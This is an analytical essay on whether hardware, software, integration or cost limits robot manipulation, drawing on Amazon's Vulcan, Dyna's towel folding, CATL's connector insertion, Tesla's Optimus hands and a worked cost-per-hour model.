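Amazon's Vulcan robot puts items away with a gripper that has two flat paddles. The paddles hold the item while conveyor belts inside them feed it into a compartment, and a bar pushes the other items aside to make room. To take items out, Vulcan uses an arm with a suction cup and a camera. Force sensing also matters, because earlier industrial robots could not detect unexpected contact and, according to Amazon, either stopped or smashed through it. Vulcan works in an area without people, and mobile robots bring it the pods that contain the compartments.

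Amazon also chose which work to give the robot. The Boston Globe's *Amazon’s newest robot, made in Massachusetts, gains a sense of touch* reports that Vulcan works mainly on the highest and lowest compartments, which spares workers from stretching and bending. It can handle about three-quarters of the items in Amazon's warehouses, according to Live Science's *Amazon's new warehouse robot has a 'sense of touch'*. It works at close to human speed and, as Barchart reports, for up to 20 hours a day.

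Vulcan's reliability is less clear. Based on interviews with roboticists, Rivière and Denain put the success rate of warehouse robots of this kind at over 99%. Huxiu reports that between January and March 2025, Vulcan succeeded in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts to extract an item, or 90.9%. It also passed about 19.4% of requests to people because it failed to plan a way to get the item out. If it attempted all the other requests, it completed about 73% of the total. Vulcan may have improved in the following year, and the roboticists may have had other robots in mind. But in early 2025, its success rate was well below the 99% that Epoch's definition of the task requires.

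When a robot fails a pick, a worker has to take over. Another robot may also have to carry the whole pod to a different station, which adds to warehouse traffic.

*Stow* (2025), Amazon's paper on its robot for putting items away, analyses 100,000 attempts in a working warehouse, with people checking the outcomes. The robot did well when it placed an item in free space or stacked it. Its failures there came mainly from calibration errors and from uncertainty about the position and shape of the item it was holding. It succeeded less often when it had to sweep other items aside, because that involves many contacts at once. So with a gripper made for the job, the remaining problems were mostly in perception and control. Failed plans for picking are harder to classify, because the software may have overlooked a way to reach the item or the arm may have been too bulky to get there.

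Amazon's Robin arm, which lifts packages out of a pile, shows the effect of software more clearly. Engineers trained a model on records of real grasps to predict which ones would succeed. Huxiu reports that this raised the success rate from 92.28% to 93.73%, eliminating about a fifth of the failures without a new gripper.

Amazon has been cautious about expanding its use of robot arms. Fortune (2025) reported that the company planned to install Vulcan at more American and German sites in 2026, before a global rollout. By October 2026, according to Huxiu, Amazon had more than a million robots, but only a few thousand were arms that could pick up goods or packages. It expected to more than double the number of arms during 2026 and to expand Vulcan's use in 2027. Amazon introduced Blue Jay, a system of several coordinated arms, in October 2025 but no longer used it by February 2026, according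 to a note added to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025).

### Folding towels and inserting connectors

Dyna Robotics mainly changed the software. Its DYNA-1 model folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, and 99.4% of the folds succeeded. Rivière and Denain put its speed at about 60% of a person's. But the robot averaged about one napkin every 100 seconds, which implies that a person needs about a minute. Either the fold was elaborate or the comparison overstated the robot's relative speed.

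In commercial use, DYNA's system folded over 200,000 towels for ten business customers in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. At the pace of the napkin test, one robot working nonstop would have folded about 78,000, so the company must have used several robots or folded towels faster than napkins. The robot also folded laundry in an office lobby and a parking lot, so it didn't need one carefully arranged room. But it relied on uniform items, whereas a household robot would have to fold everything from socks to bedsheets.

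The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs. It claims 99% reliability at human speed, which is impressive because the connectors are on flexible cables that twist and sag. In a laboratory test with rigid connectors, another robot succeeded every time but took 27 seconds per insertion.

Rivière and Denain do not describe how CATL adapted the gripper or the software. The workplace probably helped a lot, since on a production line the same connector can be in nearly the same position each time. Rivière and Denain gave cable work inside a PC one of the lowest grades because the robot would have to reach into a cramped case where it can see little. The difficulty of plugging in a cable can therefore depend greatly on where the socket is.

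The table compares the three cases. A dash means that the accounts above do not give the information.

| | Vulcan | DYNA | CATL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 90.9% of attempted picks in early 2025 | 99.4% of napkins; 99% of towels accepted | 99%, by the company's count |
| Speed compared with a person | Close to human | About 60% | About the same |
| Human help | About 19.4% of requests passed on | None in 24 hours | – |
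| Main change | Gripper and workplace | Software | – |

### Hands that wear out

Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, is the best-documented case of hardware problems. Musk has said that its hand and forearm "are the majority of the engineering difficulty of the entire robot", as quoted in Prof G Media's *Why Tech Is Irrationally Obsessed With Humanoid Robots*. *谁在卡灵巧手的脖子？* (2026), a column on the Chinese technology site TMTPost, reports that Tesla had to pause some production in 2025 and was left with a stock of robots without hands.

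时代财经's *单只成本超6000美元，只能用6周！马斯克也解不开的机器人灵巧手到底难在哪？* (2026) reports figures from the Chinese outlet LatePost on Optimus robots training to sort parcels. Each hand cost over $6,000 and lasted six weeks, and replacing hands and other worn parts cost nearly $100,000 a year per robot. These figures are roughly consistent but cannot all be exact, because replacing two hands every six weeks would alone cost about $104,000 a year.

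Tesla has confirmed the problem but not these figures. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) describes the company's earnings call that October. Musk said Tesla still had to make sure the robot would not wear out after a month of use. He agreed that the hand was the main hardware issue, because the fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects but survive constant wear, and they cannot heal. An Optimus engineer also named the robot's custom gears as a reliability concern.

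Other companies have similar trouble. An industry insider told 时代财经 that in a year the average life of linkage hands had risen from half a month to two or three months. Few makers of tendon hands or hands with motors in the fingers would promise more than a month. This fits the earlier estimate that a hand rated for 300,000 cycles would last 30 to 38 days in a warehouse.

Wear is a hardware limit, since even a perfect policy cannot stop a tendon from fraying, but a gentler policy might make the hand last longer by avoiding collisions and squeezing less. Short laboratory trials would miss most of this wear, because a new hand can make 50 grasps without trouble even if it would break in its second month.

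A better hand would not be enough to finish Optimus either. Musk said Tesla was still working through problems with the design of its AI. The company plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks to make up for a lack of data. It is also struggling to manufacture the robot. The Information reported in *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* that output rose about tenfold in a few months, but the hands and the automated production equipment caused problems. Owens (2026) confirms in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* that early production has started in Fremont. Tesla expects to deliver robots to outside customers around the end of 2027.

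### Sorting Newman's list

*14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) lists obstacles that demonstration videos can hide. A video may show the one success in 100 attempts, or a scene arranged to avoid whatever the robot cannot do. The table sorts several of these obstacles into body, software, integration (fitting the robot into a particular workplace) and cost.

| Obstacle | Category | Why the placement is uncertain |
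|---|---|---|
| A hand that is flexible, sensitive, strong and reliable at once | Body | Current hands match human ones on some measures, but not on all together |
| Touch sensors that survive heavy use | Body or cost | Frequent replacement would solve the problem at a price |
| Coordinating fingers and handling floppy materials | Software | Fast reactions may also require touch sensors |
| Understanding a cluttered scene | Software | An extra camera can help too |
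| Planning a task and changing the plan | Software | The robot's body limits which plans are possible |
| Knowing where supplies are and what the customer wants | Integration or software | Someone has to provide the facts, but the robot has to use them sensibly |
| Strength, endurance and power for electronics | Body | Wheeled robots can carry more weight, so they have less trouble |

Touch is the most disputed limit. In Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can't Do Science* (2026), Benjie Holson argues that if cameras remain good enough as tasks get harder, useful manipulation will require collecting data, not inventing anything. The roboticist Nathan Lepora replies that relying on vision alone "is not a safe bet", because the benefits of vision may run out. The Robot Olympics results support Holson for tasks where cameras can see the robot touching the object, but finding a key in a bag may still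 require touch sensors.

Strength is another point of disagreement. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that today's robots could not do every human task even with the best possible software. An average man can lift at least 20 kilograms with each hand, but the article puts the limit at 9 kilograms for NASA's Robonaut 2 hand and 4 kilograms for the Shadow hand. A reader replied that robots can do useful chores when people teleoperate them. Both can be right, because useful chores are only some of the tasks humans do. These figures are a poor guide to the newest hands, since Boston Dynamics reports a much higher load for its latest one.

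It is even harder to tell from general statements about robots whether hardware or software is the limit. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* attributes the rarity of general-purpose robots to a lack of physical intuition rather than of hardware. Musk's remark about the hand and forearm does not necessarily contradict this, because he was describing where Tesla's engineers spend their effort, and a part can take most of the effort to build without being what limits the finished robot.

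### The argument that cost is the real limit

A robot that can do a job may still cost more than the person who already does it. Michelle Lee, whose company Medra AI develops laboratory robots, says in Nautilus that an automated centrifuge costs $80,000 and an ordinary one $2,000, even though the main difference is software. Manufacturers have automated only a few hundred of the 8,000 to 10,000 kinds of scientific instrument in use. Lee therefore wants robots that can use the cheap instruments.

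The robot itself is only part of the cost. SemiAnalysis says a conventional industrial robot needs its own fenced-off cell, with everything inside arranged to suit it. Understanding AI adds that robots must be affordable to train and repair, work for hours without breaking down, and be very safe near people.

A simple formula puts these costs on the same scale as a wage:

cost of an hour's worth of human work = (purchase + upkeep + human help, per robot hour) ÷ speed compared with a person

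A hypothetical robot costs $100,000 to buy and install, lasts three years, and works 6,000 hours a year. The purchase comes to $5.56 an hour, and upkeep of $10,000 a year adds $1.67. Twice an hour, a worker who costs $25 an hour spends three minutes on an item the robot cannot handle, which adds $2.50. The total is $9.72 an hour. If the robot works at half human speed, the work a person does in an hour costs $19.44. That is less than the worker's $25, but small changes in these figures can make the robot more expensive.

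| Change to the example | Cost of an hour's worth of human work |
|---|---|
| None | $19 |
| Full human speed | $10 |
| A quarter of human speed | $39 |
| Lasts six years | $14 |
| Lasts one year | $42 |
| No human help | $14 |
| Human help ten times an hour | $39 |
| Upkeep of $100,000 a year | $49 |
| Works 2,000 hours a year | $48 |

With the other inputs fixed, this robot must work at 39% of human speed to cost no more than the worker. Speed therefore matters more in paid work than Epoch's summary suggests, unless the robot is very cheap. Upkeep of $100,000, close to the figure reported for Optimus, would make the robot cost about twice as much as the worker.

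The example also shows that cost is rarely a separate limit from hardware and software. A short working life usually comes from the hardware, frequent requests for help often come from the software, and low speed can come from either. Cost is a separate limit when a robot already works well enough but is too expensive to buy or install.

It is unclear how far that price will fall. 时代财经 reports that hands make up 20 to 25% of the cost of a humanoid, and that makers in China sold only about 19,200 of them in 2025. The people it interviewed expect larger volumes to bring prices down. TMTPost is more doubtful, because workers assemble most hands under a microscope and have to adjust and rework each one individually. It reports that a hand costs almost as much to make in a batch of 10,000 as in a batch of 100. That may change if machines learn to assemble hands, which is itself a difficult manipulation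 task.

Price already looks less important in homes. Rivière and Denain estimate that a $20,000 robot would pay for itself in about two years if it replaced a weekly cleaner at $175 a visit. The obstacle is that no robot can yet do the cleaner's whole job. Prof G Media argues that cost is hardly the biggest problem for humanoids, since none can use its fingers like a person or run for more than four hours on a charge. Cost best explains why companies still give people jobs that robots can do, but it doesn't explain why no robot cooks a full meal.

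### Why working robots give a biased picture

Companies deploy robots where current bodies and software are already good enough. Aaron Parness, who led Vulcan's development, told Barchart that if the robot had to do every pick and stow, "it would never happen". Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes for the logistics company GXO under a paid contract, according to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)*. Totes are storage bins, which are much easier to grip than the loose items inside them. By contrast, Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, reports that Stanford's AI Index found robots failing at about 88% of household tasks.

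This selection, like developers' choice of test tasks, can hide the real bottleneck. Suppose a warehouse stocks 1,000 kinds of item and its robot can handle 750. Of the rest, 200 require a slimmer gripper and 50 require better planning. The company gives the robot only the 750 kinds it can handle, and its few failures with those come from calibration errors. Someone who studied the robot at work would conclude that software was the limit, although a slimmer gripper would add four times as many kinds of item as better planning. If instead 200 kinds required better planning and 50 required a slimmer gripper, the same records of its failures would hide a software limit.

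Tesla chose to build a humanlike hand for general use instead of starting with a job that a simpler gripper could do, so it ran into problems that Amazon avoided. Its experience shows how hard it is to make such a hand durable, but not how many jobs need one.

The most useful records would cover the tasks that robots don't attempt. Records of Vulcan's failed plans are a rare example. Amazon could replay each failed plan in simulation, first with a better planner and then with a slimmer arm. The share of failed items that the robot could handle after each change would show whether software or hardware was the bigger limit on that job.
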